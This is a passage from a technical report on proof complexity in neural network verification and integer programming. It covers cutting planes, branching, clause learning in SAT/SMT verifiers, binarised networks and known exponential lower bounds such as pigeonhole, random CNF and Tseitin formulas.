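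For polytopes not contained in the unit cube, the factor cn becomes c·√n times the diameter. The theorem gives no useful bound when coefficients are unrestricted. Dadush and Tiwari proved that a tree never needs coefficients larger than (nd)^(O(n²)), where d is the diameter, but substituting this value makes the size bound exponential. Fleming and colleagues left the unrestricted case open. Where the theorem applies, exponential lower bounds for cutting planes imply exponential lower bounds for trees.

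### Cutting and branching together

Modern integer programming solvers combine cutting planes with branching. Basu and colleagues prove that combining Chvátal–Gomory cuts with branching on single variables can be exponentially better than using either alone. Some problems that are easy with one method are very hard with the other. In the earlier example with 41 variables, one cut replaced a million nodes. Branching is much better for proving that every integer point in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, h) has x₂ ≤ 0. Branching on x₁ leaves only the corner (0, 0) on one side and (1, 0) on the other, so the proof has two leaves. Chvátal–Gomory cuts lower the top corner slowly, and the number needed grows at least in proportion to h. For h = 2³⁰, which takes only 31 bits to write, that is on the order of a billion cuts.

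Their theorem then gives a family of problems that have polynomial-size proofs when cuts and branching are combined but require exponential-size proofs when either is used alone. It holds for any kinds of cut and branching that complement each other in this way, under mild conditions that Basu and colleagues say all known methods meet. Combining methods that rest on the same case distinctions gains much less. For example, when all variables are 0 or 1, split cuts from single variables can simulate every tree that branches on single variables without making the proof longer.

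### Cuts in neural network verifiers

The convex-hull inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues have a mixed-integer version, which Ross Anderson, Huchette and colleagues developed in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2020). For the neuron s₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ with both inputs between −1 and 1, one of these inequalities is

$$z_1 \le 2x_1 + 2 - \delta_1.$$

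It is a split cut. If δ₁ = 0, then z₁ = 0 and the right side is at least 0. If δ₁ = 1, then z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2x₁ + 1. Adding three quarters of the cut to one quarter of z₁ ≤ 3δ₁ removes the phase variable and gives z₁ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 1.5, the inequality that proved the two-neuron property at the root. But each cut of this kind involves only one neuron, and a cancelling pair needs a cut that involves both neurons.

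GCP-CROWN accepts any linear inequality over inputs, neuron outputs and phase variables, from any layers. It takes its cuts from a general mixed-integer solver and uses them in bound propagation on a graphics processor. The weak point is the solver, which may find no cuts before the time limit on a large network. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore derive cuts from the search tree itself. Their method, BICCOS, starts from a closed subproblem in which certain neurons Z⁺ are active and others Z⁻ inactive. No counterexample has this combination of phases, so

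$$\sum_{i \in Z^+} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in Z^-} \delta_i \;\le\; |Z^+| - 1.$$

For instance, if a subproblem closes with neurons 1 and 3 inactive, the cut is δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1. This cut doesn't help elsewhere in the same tree, because every other subproblem fixes at least one of these neurons as active and so already satisfies it. BICCOS therefore drops neurons that seem to contribute little to the bound and checks whether the subproblem still closes. If it does, the shorter cut can exclude points in other branches. BICCOS can also grow several shallow trees before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another.

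The table compares search without cuts (β-CROWN), GCP-CROWN with solver cuts, and the automatic version of BICCOS, which adds solver cuts on smaller networks. The first four networks classify digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR), and the last two rows are competition benchmarks with much larger networks. Subproblem counts are averaged over verified instances that needed branching.

| Network or benchmark | Verified without cuts | Verified with solver cuts | Verified with BICCOS | Subproblems without cuts | Subproblems with solver cuts | Subproblems with BICCOS |
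|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 3,145 | 5,469 | 2,858 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 63,810 | 28,559 | 9,903 |
| CIFAR, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% | 1,566 | 18,271 | 10,060 |
| CIFAR, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 18,106 | 17,310 | 12,783 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% | 1,886 | 1,884 | 1,216 |
| TinyImageNet | 67.5% | 67.0% | 70.0% | 907 | 809 | 874 |

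BICCOS verifies the most instances in every row, but the subproblem counts are harder to interpret. On CNN-A-Mix-4 they rise more than sixfold, probably in part because the averages for the methods with cuts include hard instances that only those methods could finish. On TinyImageNet the "solver cuts" column is 11% below the column without cuts even though the solver returned no cuts, so differences of that size are not evidence about the effect of cuts.

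*Clip-and-Verify* uses linear inequalities to shrink the input box instead of keeping them as permanent cuts. The two-neuron network illustrates this, with numbers calculated for this report. Its root relaxation gave y ≤ 1.5 − x₂/2, so y can exceed 1.5 only where x₂ < 0, and the verifier can discard the upper half of the box. This shrinks the range of s₁ to [−2, 3] and lowers the bound on y from 2 to 1.8. Repeating the step gives 1.67 and then 1.59, but the bound never reaches 1.5 in finitely many steps, whereas one split finishes the proof.

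Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) call this relaxed clipping in *Clip-and-Verify*. Their second version, complete clipping, uses the inequalities to tighten the bounds of individual neurons directly, which is more precise but slower. On three benchmarks where the verifier splits inputs, they measured the following totals.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Time (s) | Properties verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
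| lsnc | none | 142,293,985 | 115 | 40 |
| lsnc | relaxed | 92,402,227 | 99 | 40 |
| lsnc | complete | 5,334,421 | 84 | 40 |
| ACAS Xu | none | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| ACAS Xu | relaxed | 3,124,100 | 151 | 139 |
| ACAS Xu | complete | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |
| NN4Sys | none | 4,440,252 | 1,581 | 194 |
| NN4Sys | relaxed | 2,691,750 | 1,194 | 194 |
| NN4Sys | complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 | 194 |

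On the lsnc benchmark, complete clipping reduces the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only about a quarter. On the NN4Sys benchmark, it halves the number of subproblems but takes 80% longer. A certificate for such a run would also have to justify every tightened bound, so its size would shrink by a smaller percentage than the number of subproblems.

When the verifier splits neurons, clipping and cuts together verify more instances than either does alone. On CIFAR-100, clipping raised the number of verified instances from 119 to 126 without cuts, and from 121 to 131 with cuts from BICCOS. The hardest test was a stability property of a neural controller for a quadrotor. Without clipping, the search had not finished after three days. With complete clipping, the verifier proved the property in about 29 hours, using roughly 1.5 billion subproblems.

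## How much do clause learning and SAT encodings shorten proofs?

The cuts that BICCOS derives from closed subproblems are logical statements in arithmetic form. For example, δ₁ + δ₃ ≥ 1 means that neuron 1 or neuron 3 is active. A SAT solver, which searches for truth values that satisfy a logical formula, stores such statements as clauses and combines them into new ones. Some neural network verifiers now contain a SAT solver. For networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1, a SAT solver can do the entire verification.

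### Resolution and its tree-like form

Beyersdorff (2026), in *Introduction to Proof Complexity*, defines a literal as a variable or its negation, and a clause as a finite set of literals. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true. Resolution has a single rule: from (C or x) and (D or not x), derive (C or D). The rule is sound because x is either true or false, so C or D has to make up for the literal that fails. A refutation ends with the empty clause, which nothing satisfies. Take these four clauses:

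$$(p \lor q), \quad (p \lor \neg q), \quad (\neg p \lor r), \quad (\neg p \lor \neg r).$$

Resolving the first two gives p, resolving the last two gives not p, and resolving these results gives the empty clause.

A solver that only backtracks would try p false, find that q false violates (p or q) and q true violates (p or not q), and then set p true and branch on r in the same way. Its search tree has four leaves, each with a violated clause. If we work up from the leaves and resolve at each node on the variable branched on there, we get the same three steps. Every backtracking run gives a refutation in this way. The refutation is tree-like, meaning that it uses each derived clause only once, so a derived clause needed in two branches has to be derived twice.

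Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids this repetition. With p false, the clause (p or q) forces q to be true, which violates (p or not q). The solver resolves the two clauses and stores the result, p, for use in every later branch. Kremer, Ábrahám and Ganesh (2021), in *On the proof complexity of MCSAT*, show how such a search can reproduce any resolution step. To derive (C or D), the solver sets all literals of C and D to false. Then (C or x) forces x to be true, which violates (D or not x), and the solver learns (C or D) and restarts. Real solvers are less free in what they learn, but Kremer and colleagues report that idealised versions, which always make the right decisions, still match general resolution up to a polynomial factor.

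The saving can be nearly exponential. In *Near optimal separation of tree-like and general resolution*, Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson construct formulas of size n that have general refutations of size O(n), while every tree-like refutation has size at least exp(Ω(n/log n)). As the title indicates, the gap can't be much larger.

### Adding linear arithmetic

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treat linear inequalities as Boolean variables, called atoms. A SAT solver chooses truth values for the atoms, and a linear arithmetic solver checks whether the chosen inequalities can hold together. If they can't, it returns a theory lemma, a clause that is true for all real numbers and excludes that combination. For example, (x ≤ 1 or y ≤ 1 or x + y > 2) is a theory lemma. A Farkas certificate proves such a lemma.

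The proof for the two-neuron network fits this format. Let p mean that the first neuron is active. The certificate for the active leaf proves the lemma (not p), the one for the inactive leaf proves (p), and one resolution step finishes the proof. Clause learning can also make up for the bad branching order in the earlier example, where splitting on the second neuron first led to four leaves. Neither certificate depends on the second neuron's phase, so a solver that finds these certificates in the first half of the tree learns (p) and (not p) there and can skip the second half.

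In *PICID*, the SAT solver CaDiCaL chooses phases and Marabou does the arithmetic. When Marabou refutes a case, PICID traces the bounds in the Farkas vector back to their origins, as in proof minimisation, and adds the negation of every decision it reaches to the learned clause. The clause therefore omits decisions that the refutation did not use.

Robere and colleagues defined two proof systems for solvers of this kind. Both extend resolution with lemmas from a theory T, which here is linear arithmetic.

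- In **Res(T)**, a lemma may contain only atoms that already occur in the input formula.
- In **Res\*(T)**, a lemma may also introduce new atoms.

Kremer and colleagues prove that Res\*(T) also matches MCSAT, a solver design that guesses values for the real variables as well as for the atoms. They warn that counting proof steps leaves out the work of proving the lemmas, which can take doubly exponential time in non-linear arithmetic. For linear arithmetic this work is small, because Farkas certificates have polynomial size.

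### Counting the lemmas a proof needs

Hadarean, Horn and King (2015), in *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs*, show how to prove that Res(T) refutations need many theory lemmas. A conflict is a set of literals that the theory cannot satisfy together, and it is minimal if every smaller subset is satisfiable. An assignment of truth values to all atoms is critical if it makes every input clause true and contains exactly one minimal conflict. A set of critical assignments is non-interfering if none of them contains the conflict of another. They prove that every Res(T) refutation has at least as many theory lemmas as there are assignments in any non-interfering set.

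The proof uses the first clause in the refutation that a critical assignment makes false. Such a clause exists because the final empty clause is false. It must be a theory lemma, because the assignment makes all input clauses true and resolving two true clauses gives a true clause. The negations of the lemma's literals all belong to the assignment and form a conflict, which must include the assignment's only minimal conflict. If two critical assignments made the same lemma false, each would contain the other's minimal conflict, which non-interference rules out.

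Hadarean and colleagues applied the theorem to a program in which N threads each add one to a shared counter. The number of lemmas needed to prove that the counter never exceeds N grows factorially. They say the theorem generalises older arguments about "diamond" formulas, which had long been known to be hard for solvers.

### The cancelling pairs again

Write aᵢ for ReLU(xᵢ) and bᵢ for ReLU(−xᵢ), so that the cancelling-pair network outputs the sum of all aᵢ − bᵢ − xᵢ, and a violation means y ≥ 1/4. (The calculations in this subsection are made here and not taken from a publication.) For a neuron with input s and output z, PICID's proof files contain "if s ≥ 0 then z = s, otherwise z ≤ 0", and separately z ≥ 0. In clause form the conditional is

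$$(s < 0 \;\lor\; z = s), \qquad (s \ge 0 \;\lor\; z \le 0).$$

For each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns, take the input whose coordinates are 1/2 or −1/2 with these signs. Give every atom the truth value it has at this input, except the violation, which we set to true. All clauses hold. Without the violation there is no conflict, since the input itself satisfies everything else. A conflict therefore has to contain the violation and enough literals to keep every pair's contribution at or below zero:

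- If xᵢ is positive, aᵢ = xᵢ and bᵢ ≥ 0 achieve this.
- If xᵢ is negative, aᵢ ≤ 0 and bᵢ = −xᵢ do.

With only the atoms listed so far and the bounds on single variables, no other literals give a tight enough bound, so each pattern has exactly one minimal conflict. Where two patterns differ in sign, neither assignment contains the other's literals. The assignments are therefore non-interfering, and Res(T) needs at least 2ⁿ lemmas.

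However, PICID's actual files violate the uniqueness condition because they also contain z ≥ s for every neuron, expressed through an auxiliary variable. For a negative xᵢ, the inequality bᵢ ≥ −xᵢ can then replace the equation bᵢ = −xᵢ. Most patterns therefore have several minimal conflicts, and the theorem as stated does not apply.

The lower bound still holds because its proof requires only that the literals shared by any two assignments be satisfiable together, a weaker condition than uniqueness. No lemma can then be false under both assignments. If two patterns differ at pair i, the only literals they share about this pair are the ones that hold for every input, and the point xᵢ = 0, aᵢ = 1/2, bᵢ = 0 satisfies all of them. This remains true if we add the triangle inequalities. If the pairs on which the patterns agree keep their real values, the output is at least 1/2, so the violation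 is also satisfied. For n = 20, every proof needs at least 1,048,576 lemmas.

Res(T) does not quite cover PICID's bound-tightening lemmas, because they can introduce bounds that do not occur in the input. As with trees, using the assumed violation to tighten bounds reduces the number of phase conflicts by at most half.

Res\*(T) may introduce the atom gᵢ, meaning aᵢ − bᵢ ≤ xᵢ. This is the half of the equation ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) = xᵢ that the proof needs, and it served as a split cut in the previous section. Three lemmas per pair are enough:

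$$(a_i \ne x_i \lor b_i < 0 \lor g_i), \qquad (a_i > 0 \lor b_i \ne -x_i \lor g_i), \qquad (x_i \ge 0 \lor -x_i \ge 0).$$

Six resolution steps with the encoding's clauses yield each gᵢ. One more lemma rules out that all the gᵢ hold together with the violation, and n + 1 steps then reach the empty clause. The proof uses 3n + 1 lemmas and 7n + 1 resolution steps in total, or 61 and 141 for n = 20.

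This proof uses each derived clause only once, so it is tree-like, and all of the saving comes from the new atom rather than from clause reuse. A branch-and-bound verifier that could branch on gᵢ would do equally well without clause learning. Where gᵢ is false, one neuron split closes the case, so the whole tree has 2n + 1 leaves. But the verifier has to introduce an inequality relating two neurons, which a solver that only decides phases never does.

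### Binarised networks and counting

In a binarised network, every neuron outputs 0 or 1 and every weight is 1 or −1. A neuron tests whether its weighted sum is at least zero, so these are not ReLU networks, but their verification problem is purely logical. Suppose a neuron outputs y = 1 exactly when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0. Since −x₂ equals (not x₂) − 1, this is the same as

$$y \;\leftrightarrow\; x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 \ge 2.$$

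A binarized neuron is on if and only if at least k of its literals are true. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) call this a conditional cardinality constraint in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*.

To encode inputs such as pixel values as Boolean variables, Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, first round them to multiples of a fixed step size. They then write an integer between 3 and 7, for example, as 3 plus the sum of four Boolean variables. Extra clauses force the true variables to come first, so 5 is always written 1, 1, 0, 0.

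A SAT solver accepts only clauses, and translating the constraints directly takes too many of them. If y is true, at least one literal in every group of n − k + 1 must be true. If y is false, at least one in every group of k must be false. The neuron above needs 6 clauses, but one with n = 20 and k = 10 needs 352,716. Practical encodings therefore add auxiliary variables. Sequential counters keep a running count of true literals and use on the order of nk variables and clauses. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses cardinality networks, which are circuits that sort the literals so that the true ones come first. At least k literals are true exactly when the k-th output is true. Jia and Rinard put the size of these networks at the order of n log² k. Even so, according to Yang and colleagues, the formula for a few hundred neurons can reach millions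 of clauses.

Resolution is bad at counting, as the pigeonhole principle shows. Its clauses place each of n + 1 pigeons in one of n holes and forbid any two from sharing a hole. Haken proved that every resolution refutation of these clauses has size exponential in n. A clause can only exclude one combination of values and cannot directly express that at most n pigeons have a place. With linear inequalities, the proof takes a few lines. Each pigeon contributes at least 1 to the total and each hole allows at most 1, so adding the inequalities gives the contradiction n ≥ n + 1. However, the auxiliary variables of a counter let resolution refer to partial sums, so Haken's bound does not automatically apply to an encoded network.

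Pseudo-Boolean solvers work with linear inequalities over Boolean variables. Jia and Rinard write a neuron as two of them, which for the example are

$$x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 + 2\,\neg y \ge 2, \qquad x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 \le 1 + 2y.$$

The variable y switches off one inequality or the other, much as the phase variable does in the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU. The solver RoundingSat can add and round such inequalities, so it can use short counting arguments.

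Jia and Rinard instead modified a SAT solver to handle the cardinality constraints directly, using counters for the literals already decided. They reported a speedup of more than 100 times over the unmodified solver. CryptoMiniSat-BNN, by Yang and colleagues, also handles the constraints directly, and it writes proofs. Whenever a neuron's constraint forces a value, the solver can record the reason as an ordinary clause, such as (y or not x₁ or not x₃) for the neuron above, and a formally verified checker confirms the clause by counting.

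Yang and colleagues compared the three approaches on 125 robustness properties that hold, with 500 seconds per property.

| Solver | A neuron is represented by | Solved | Solved and proof checked | Mean solving time (s), timeouts counted as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | clauses | 77 | 77 | 478 |
| RoundingSat | pseudo-Boolean inequalities | 123 | 67 | 72 |
| CryptoMiniSat-BNN | one cardinality constraint | 125 | 124 | 16 |

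Proof complexity alone would not have predicted this order. The clauses that CryptoMiniSat-BNN extracts from a neuron all follow from the direct encoding, so its proofs are essentially resolution proofs that list only the clauses they need. RoundingSat uses a stronger proof format, yet it solved two fewer properties, and its checker finished only 67 of its 123 proofs in time. On these networks, the compact representation apparently mattered more than the ability to count. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug in how CryptoMiniSat-BNN tracked its constraints.

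### Measured gains on ReLU networks

PICID's evaluation compares it with a version of Marabou without clause learning that writes proofs in the same format. The table covers properties that hold, and the times are means over the queries that every compared method solved.

| Benchmark | Proved, Marabou | Proved, PICID | Proving time, Marabou (s) | Proving time, PICID (s) | Checking time, Marabou (s) | Checking time, PICID (s) |
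|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82 | 95 | 522 | 226 | 395 | 114 |
| cersyve | 7 | 8 | 174 | 64 | 103 | 27 |
| SafeNLP | 202 | 246 | 94 | 19 | 62 | 10 |
| MNIST | 165 | 209 | 343 | 75 | 8.4 | 2.9 |

PICID proves properties 2.3 to 5 times faster than the baseline. Checking times, a rough guide to proof size, fall by a factor of 2.9 to 5.9. Not all of this improvement is due to clause learning, because PICID also combines Marabou's branching rule with one from SAT solving and records only the lemmas that remain after minimisation. Results are mixed for properties that fail. On MNIST, PICID found 25 counterexamples and the baseline found 36.

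NeuralSAT, another verifier built around clause learning, proved 135 ACAS Xu properties in far less time. Its proofs contain less detail, so its checker has to call a mixed-integer solver to supply what is missing. That checker confirmed 58 proofs, while the checker for PICID's format fully confirmed 94 of 95.

Learned clauses can also be reused in later queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses them when a later query concerns the same network with a smaller input region or a stricter definition of a violation, because any phase combination that was impossible before is still impossible. If a verifier can't settle a box and cuts it in half, both halves can use the clauses learned on the whole box, whereas a tree would have to derive them again in each half.

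In Marabou, this reuse cut the mean time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds on 491 queries about a controller for spacecraft docking, all of which needed input splitting. When searching for the largest perturbation that each of 1,000 digit images can tolerate, the verifier finished 185 images instead of 160, and the mean time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. Reuse helped less in finding small sets of pixels that are enough to fix a network's classification of a traffic sign. It shrank these sets by only 0.5%, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, averaged over the 70 of 1,000 images where there was anything to reuse.

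The clauses rarely took effect. In the digit task, Marabou recorded 107 conflicts per image, and inherited clauses closed a case or fixed a phase only about 8 times. This is probably because the basic method stores every decision leading to a closed case, so the clause closes a later case only if all of those decisions recur. PICID's analysis of the Farkas vector produces shorter clauses, which should apply more often, but Elsaleh and colleagues did not test that combination.

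## Which problems are known to need exponentially long proofs?

Clause learning can shorten a search only if a short resolution proof exists, and many formulas have none. Similar lower bounds hold for cutting planes and for trees that branch on general disjunctions. The problems in this section come from logic and combinatorics, not from neural networks.

### Pigeonholes in resolution

In 1985, Haken proved the first exponential lower bound for unrestricted resolution, using the pigeonhole clauses with n + 1 pigeons and n holes. Beame and Pitassi simplified the proof in 1996 and showed that, for large n, every refutation of these clauses has at least 2^(n/20) clauses. They considered only assignments that put n pigeons in n different holes and leave one pigeon out.

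1. On these assignments, "pigeon i is not in hole j" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole j". We can therefore rewrite every clause without negations.
2. Give each clause a score, the smallest number of statements "pigeon i has a hole" that together imply it on these assignments. The given clauses score at most 1. The empty clause scores n + 1, because if we drop the statement about one pigeon, the assignment that leaves out that pigeon satisfies all the others. A resolvent scores at most the sum of its two premises, so the first clause to score above (n + 1)/3 scores at most 2(n + 1)/3.
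3. This clause C must be long. Let S be a smallest set of pigeons whose statements imply it, and let s be their number. For each pigeon i in S, some assignment leaves out i and makes C false. Now take a pigeon outside S and give its hole h to i. Every pigeon in S then has a hole, so C must be true. The only variable that became true is "i is in h", so C contains it. Repeating this for all pairs gives s(n + 1 − s) variables, which is at least 2(n + 1)²/9.
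4. Suppose a refutation has fewer than 2^(n/20) clauses, and call a clause long if it has at least (n + 1)²/10 variables. Some variable occurs in at least a tenth of the long clauses. Setting it to true removes all of them and leaves a refutation for one pigeon and one hole fewer. After about 0.329n rounds no long clause remains. But about 0.671n pigeons do, so by step 3 some clause still has slightly more than n²/10 variables, which is a contradiction.

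The bound grows slowly at first. It is only 32 for n = 100, but exceeds 10¹⁵ for n = 1,000.

### Random formulas and the width method

Random formulas can be hard too, even though they lack the regularity of pigeonhole clauses. A d-CNF is a list of clauses with d variables each. *Random CNFs are Hard for Cutting Planes* (Fleming, Pankratov and colleagues, 2017) notes that a random d-CNF is almost certainly unsatisfiable if it has more than 2ᵈ ln 2 clauses per variable, which is about 5.55 for d = 3. Chvátal and Szemerédi proved that for any fixed number of clauses per variable above this threshold, resolution refutations almost certainly have size at least exp(κn), where n is the number of variables and κ > 0 depends on the number of clauses per variable.

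Ben-Sasson and Wigderson later found a simpler way to prove such bounds. They define the width of a refutation as the number of literals in its longest clause. They show first that a short refutation can be made narrow, and then that the formula has no narrow refutation.

The proof of the first part, for tree-like refutations, is by induction. Suppose the given clauses have width at most w₀ and a search tree with S leaves branches first on x. One side, say the one where x is false, has at most S/2 leaves. By induction, the formula with x set to false has a refutation of width at most w₀ + log₂ S − 1. Putting x back into its clauses gives a derivation of the clause (x) with width at most w₀ + log₂ S. We resolve (x) with the given clauses that contain "not x" to remove that literal, then refute the remaining clauses using the other side of the tree. The whole refutation has width at most w₀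 + log₂ S. So if every refutation has width at least w, every tree-like refutation has size at least 2^(w − w₀).

For general resolution, Ben-Sasson and Wigderson repeatedly fix a literal that occurs in many wide clauses, as in step 4 above. This shows that a proof has size at least exp(c(w − w₀)²/n) for some constant c > 0. The bound is too weak to be useful for the pigeonhole clauses because some of the given clauses already have n literals and there are about n² variables.

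The second part uses a property of random formulas called expansion, which means that small sets of clauses are satisfiable and medium-sized sets contain many different variables. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (Conneryd, 2026) describes this property for a stronger proof system. For a random 3-CNF with a fixed number of clauses per variable, we can choose t proportional to n such that every set of at most t clauses is satisfiable and contains at least 1.6 times as many different variables as clauses.

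The score of a clause is the smallest number of given clauses that imply it. As before, some clause C has a score between t/2 and t. Let A be a smallest set of given clauses that implies C, and let x be a variable that occurs in only one clause D of A. Some assignment satisfies the rest of A but makes C false, so it also makes D false. Flipping x makes D true without affecting the rest of A, so C becomes true and must therefore contain x. The clauses in A have 3|A| places for variables and contain at least 1.6|A| different variables, so at least 0.2|A| variables occur only once. C therefore has at least t/10 literals. Since t/10 is proportional to n, the size bound is exponential in n.

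*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) uses width lower bounds to find errors in supposed proofs. If a supposed refutation is narrower than the bound permits, one of its steps must be invalid. If a clause cannot be derived within the refutation's width, any valid step of that width that concludes it must have a premise that cannot be derived within that width either. We can therefore trace such clauses back from the empty clause until we reach a step with no such premise, which must be invalid.

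Adding clauses makes random formulas easier to refute, but only gradually. Later improvements of Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem, cited by Fleming, Pankratov and colleagues, show that random 3-CNFs with up to n^(5/4) clauses still require exponential-size refutations. With Δ clauses per variable, plain backtracking finds a refutation of size about exp(n/Δ).

### Branching on single variables

An integer programming solver can close a leaf by linear programming, which is stronger than finding a violated clause. Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, cite programs by Jeroslow and by Chvátal for which every tree that branches on single variables is nevertheless exponential. Chvátal's are knapsack problems. A standard version of Jeroslow's asks for values of 0 or 1 with

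$$2(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n) = n, \qquad n \text{ odd}.$$

No integer solution exists because the left side is even and the right side is odd. Fractional values can still satisfy the equation until the branchings have fixed more than n/2 variables to 0, or more than n/2 to 1. By this report's calculation, every tree without redundant branchings therefore has exactly C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2) leaves, whatever the order of branching. This is 6 leaves for n = 3 and 538,257,874,440 for n = 41. As in Basu and colleagues' similar example, branching once on the sum of the variables (a general disjunction) finishes the proof with two leaves.

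Independent subproblems can also make such trees large. *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) constructs a program from m separate blocks and proves by induction that every single-variable tree has at least 2^(m+1) − 1 nodes. Whichever block the root branches on, the other m − 1 remain unsolved in both subtrees, so each extra block at least doubles the size of the tree. The trees for the cancelling-pair network grow for the same reason.

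### Cliques, colours and cutting planes

Cutting planes handle both pigeonholes and Jeroslow's equation easily, because they can count. The first problem that Pudlák proved hard for unrestricted cutting planes concerns graphs. If k vertices of a graph are all joined to one another (a clique), then k − 1 colours are not enough to give neighbours different colours. Gläser and Pfetsch (2023), in *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation*, express the opposite claim as an integer program without solutions:

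$$x_{i\ell} + x_{j\ell} \le 2 - z_{ij}, \quad \sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1} x_{i\ell} \ge 1, \quad y_i + y_j \le 1 + z_{ij}, \quad \sum_i y_i \ge k.$$

Here z_ij = 1 means that vertices i and j are joined, x_iℓ = 1 means that vertex i has colour ℓ, and y_i = 1 means that vertex i belongs to the clique. The first two inequalities describe a colouring and the last two a clique. The two pairs share only the variables z, which describe the graph.

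Pudlák's interpolation method turns a cutting-plane proof into a program that examines graphs. Once we fix a graph, each given inequality involves only x or only y, and we can split every line of the proof into an inequality about x with right side d₁ and an inequality about y with right side d₂. To add two lines, we add their d₁ values and their d₂ values. To divide a line by q and round, we round d₁/q and d₂/q down separately, and the sum of the results is never larger than (d₁ + d₂)/q rounded down. The final line, 0 ≤ −1, splits into 0 ≤ d₁ and 0 ≤ d₂ with d₁ + d₂ ≤ −1. At least one of d₁ and d₂ is therefore negative, so the given inequalities about the corresponding variables, x or y, have no solution for this graph.

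Calculating d₁ line by line is enough to show which half fails. If the graph has a k-clique, the clique half has a solution, so d₁ must be negative. If the graph can be coloured with k − 1 colours, d₁ cannot be negative. Adding edges can only lower d₁, and no step of the calculation reverses this direction. If we track −d₁ instead, the calculation is therefore a monotone real circuit, a network of two-input gates whose outputs never decrease when their inputs increase. The circuit's size is roughly the length of the proof.

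A short proof would thus give a small monotone circuit that distinguishes graphs with a k-clique from graphs that can be coloured with k − 1 colours. Pudlák proved that for graphs with r vertices and k about (r/log r)^(2/3)/8, any such circuit has at least 2^(Ω((r/log r)^(1/3))) gates, where Ω(x) means at least a positive constant times x for large x. The integer program has n variables, where n is on the order of r², so the proof has length at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/6−ε))) for every ε > 0. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but 2^(n^(1/6)) is only 1,024 when n = 1,000,000.

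The circuit bound holds only because the circuits are monotone. Gläser and Pfetsch point out that semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, can separate the same two groups of graphs in polynomial time.

### Random formulas with longer clauses

Interpolation at first worked only for problems that divide into two halves like this one. Fleming, Pankratov and colleagues and, independently, Hrubeš and Pudlák extended it to any unsatisfiable formula. Hrubeš and Pudlák divide the variables into two groups, which splits each clause into a left and a right part. For any set A of clauses, either the left parts of the clauses in A are unsatisfiable together, or the right parts of the remaining clauses are. Otherwise the two satisfying assignments together would satisfy the whole formula. A short cutting-plane proof yields a small monotone real circuit that takes A as input and identifies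 an unsatisfiable side.

For random formulas whose clauses have on the order of log n variables, no such small circuit exists. Cutting-plane refutations of these formulas therefore almost certainly have size at least 2^(n^Ω(1)), where n^Ω(1) is some fixed positive power of n. *Bounded-Depth Frege Lower Bounds for Random 3-CNFs via Deterministic Restrictions* (2024) describes reducing the clause width to a constant as an open problem, so random 3-CNFs, which are hard for resolution, might still have short cutting-plane proofs. *Average-Case Hardness of Binary-Encoded Clique in Proof and Communication Complexity* (2026) proves a lower bound of 2^(Ω(N^(1/12))) on the size of refutations of formulas that encode the claim that certain almost complete random graphs of size N contain a large clique. The bound holds even if each step may derive any inequality that follows from two earlier ones.

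### The reversal over Tseitin formulas

A Tseitin formula has one variable for each edge of a graph whose vertices are labelled 0 or 1. It requires an odd number of true edges at each vertex labelled 1 and an even number at each vertex labelled 0. If the labels add up to an odd number, the formula is unsatisfiable, because the numbers of true edges at the vertices would have to add up to an odd number, but their sum counts every true edge twice and is therefore even. For example, the formula for a triangle with labels 1, 0 and 0 is unsatisfiable.

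Urquhart proved in 1987 that these formulas require exponential-size resolution refutations on well-connected graphs. Researchers expected the same for cutting planes, a conjecture that goes back to Chvátal's 1973 paper on the method, according to *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024). Dadush and Tiwari refuted the conjecture in 2020 by translating the Stabbing Planes tree by Beame and colleagues, mentioned earlier, into a cutting planes proof.

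That tree repeatedly halves the graph. It first divides the vertices into two groups and finds the number of true edges leaving each group, by branching on questions such as "at most 7, or at least 8?". In at least one group, the parity of this number doesn't match the labels. The tree then divides that group in the same way, until it reaches a single vertex with the wrong parity of true edges. There are about log n halvings, and each count takes about log n branchings, so the tree has depth on the order of log² n and quasi-polynomial size. Resolution cannot use this method because, as with the pigeonholes, its clauses cannot express such counts.

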